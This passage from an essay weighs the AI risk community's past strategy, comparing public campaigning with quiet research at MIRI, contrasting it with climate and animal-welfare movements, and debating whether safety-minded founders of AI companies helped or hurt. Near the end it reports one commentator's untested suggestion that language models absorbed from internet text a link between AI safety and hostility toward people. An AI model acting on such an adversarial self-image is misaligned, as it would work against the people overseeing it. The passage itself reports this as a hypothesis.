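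Landau-Taylor doubts several premises of the argument for AI risk, but he thinks the strategy fails even if they are all true. He thinks only Yudkowsky, who wants to wait until people can make themselves more intelligent, has explained why slower development would lead to wiser decisions. A reader replied that most people who want to slow AI down want the time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates whether or not institutions get any wiser. This is a good answer on what the extra time is for, but alarmed officials might still race.

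Britain set up an AI safety taskforce in 2023, while the Trump administration has attacked people who warn about AI risk. Ngo is nearly as wary as Landau-Taylor. He thinks a pause in AI development could be extremely good, but that a government could easily carry one out very badly. He trusts only work that builds justified confidence between the main parties, such as the AI companies, or the United States and China.

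A modest public campaign in the 2010s would probably have done less harm than these warnings suggest, because ministers rarely start an arms race over something most scientists dismiss. That dismissal would also have limited the campaign's benefits, mostly to having trained speakers and draft policies ready when ChatGPT appeared. The campaign might also have made AI researchers more hostile, because newspapers would have run sensational coverage illustrated with robots.

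### Climate and animal welfare campaigns

People who wish the community had turned to the public often have other movements in mind. Campos and Schiff point out that campaigners presented climate change and animal welfare as social problems early on, whereas the AI risk community presented its concern as a technical problem for researchers. This affected who could help. Someone worried about animals can stop eating meat, and someone worried about the climate can join a march, but someone told that the danger is an unsolved problem in computer science can do little except become a computer scientist or fund one.

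Their best example is Henry Spira, an American animal rights campaigner with very little money. Spira kept in contact with employees of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while putting public pressure on those companies through advertisements and demonstrations until they made the changes he asked for. The AI risk community also had friendly contacts, since it knew company founders well, but before 2015 it lacked the public support to put similar pressure on them.

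Campaigners also sometimes benefit from what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a company that fears militants becomes more willing to bargain with moderates. Campos and Schiff note that studies have found both harmful and helpful effects. They also think a wider base of support would have made the movement less dependent on a few donors, such as Sam Bankman-Fried.

The comparison fails in important ways. Spira's supporters could check whether a company had kept its word, but campaigners against extinction have the same trouble measuring results as the donors do. Extinction can happen only once, so they also cannot learn from earlier cases. Even after a century without a catastrophe, people could disagree about whether a campaign had prevented one.

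Spira also asked companies for changes that left their main business intact. Revlon could change how it tested cosmetics and go on selling lipstick, but a company founded to build AGI could not give up AGI without abandoning its purpose. Climate campaigners could cite a strong scientific consensus, whereas most AI researchers before 2015 thought the danger remote or had no opinion about it. Public concern also does not guarantee success. Climate change has been a political issue for more than 30 years, yet yearly global emissions are still far above their 1990 level.

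### Working quietly

MIRI's supporters sometimes say that its own research at least did no harm. Ngo makes a version of this defence when he says that MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI "failed gracefully". The team never got past the first step, working out a theory of how intelligent agents reason, so it never built anything dangerous. If MIRI had done this work without conferences, famous friends or a public forum, it could not have introduced anyone to Thiel.

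Quiet work could have succeeded only if a small group could solve alignment before others built AGI, and the group's record gives little reason to expect that. One long-standing member of LessWrong, who admires this research, doubts that ten years of it have done a tenth of what is needed. Given a century to build the field as he liked, he would put his chance of success at perhaps one in four. Another member thinks progress has been good for so small a field, and guesses that the community has spent less on the problem in 20 years than the European physics laboratory CERN spends in one. A mathematician who contributed an early result to MIRI's research says he loves the subject but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building.

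If the Institute had said less, ambitious readers such as Shane Legg would still have met the idea in Vinge or Kurzweil, mostly in its hopeful form. The Institute could have withheld the warning, along with the online posts through which Tallinn and many later researchers found the subject. It would also have given up the outside criticism that its theories needed.

In *evalu's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant defends the early publicity, saying it made possible much of the good work people now do. Another agrees, but points to a downside that nobody was likely to foresee in 2010. He thinks language models, which companies train on internet text, have learned from it to associate AI safety with hostility between AI and people. If he is right, some of the warnings may have made AI slightly harder to align, though he offers no measurement of this effect.

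The community might have kept more of the benefits if it had gone on writing for its own readers and for academics, without trying to put a popular book into the hands of executives. One effective altruist thinks that might have been best, because a bestseller reaches careless people, including entrepreneurs. But he concedes that academics had mostly dismissed the subject, so the field might have stayed tiny.

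Musk might also have got involved without *Superintelligence*. He has said that as a student he listed AI among the five things that would most affect humanity's future, and he invested in DeepMind before the book came out.

### Alarmed founders or indifferent ones

The best defence of courting technologists and billionaires is that somebody was going to lead the AI companies, and that people who fear the technology are better leaders than people who don't. One forum participant imagined somebody much less worried about safety starting to pursue AGI three to five years later. There would have been more time to prepare, but the companies might have had no safety teams, and the researchers best placed to use the extra time might never have heard of AI risk.

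Suppose, for illustration, that founders alarmed about AI risk reduce the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points but bring AGI forward by three years. That trade is good only if each lost year would have reduced the chance by less than about 1.7 points. An extra year reduces the risk more when many people are working on safety, and the community's publicity helped recruit those people. So critics of the publicity cannot assume that, without it, the extra years would have reduced the risk as much as they would today.

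Campos and Schiff describe a community divided over this question. One side thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic care far more about the risks than companies such as Meta do. The other thinks the same two companies have done the most to speed up AI, and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how good that research is, how much the employees care, and what the chief executives really intend.

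A reader defended Anthropic to Ngo, arguing that it has done more good alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place, and that it will probably support a pause. Ngo answered that people in this position can reason in a circle. They believe the world is better off when they hold power, so they refuse to give any up, even for the cause that was supposed to justify holding it. He imagined Anthropic's staff considering a pause and concluding that they were too altruistic to be allowed to fall behind. He would think better of the company if it had made real scientific breakthroughs in alignment, because outsiders could check those without trusting anyone's motives.
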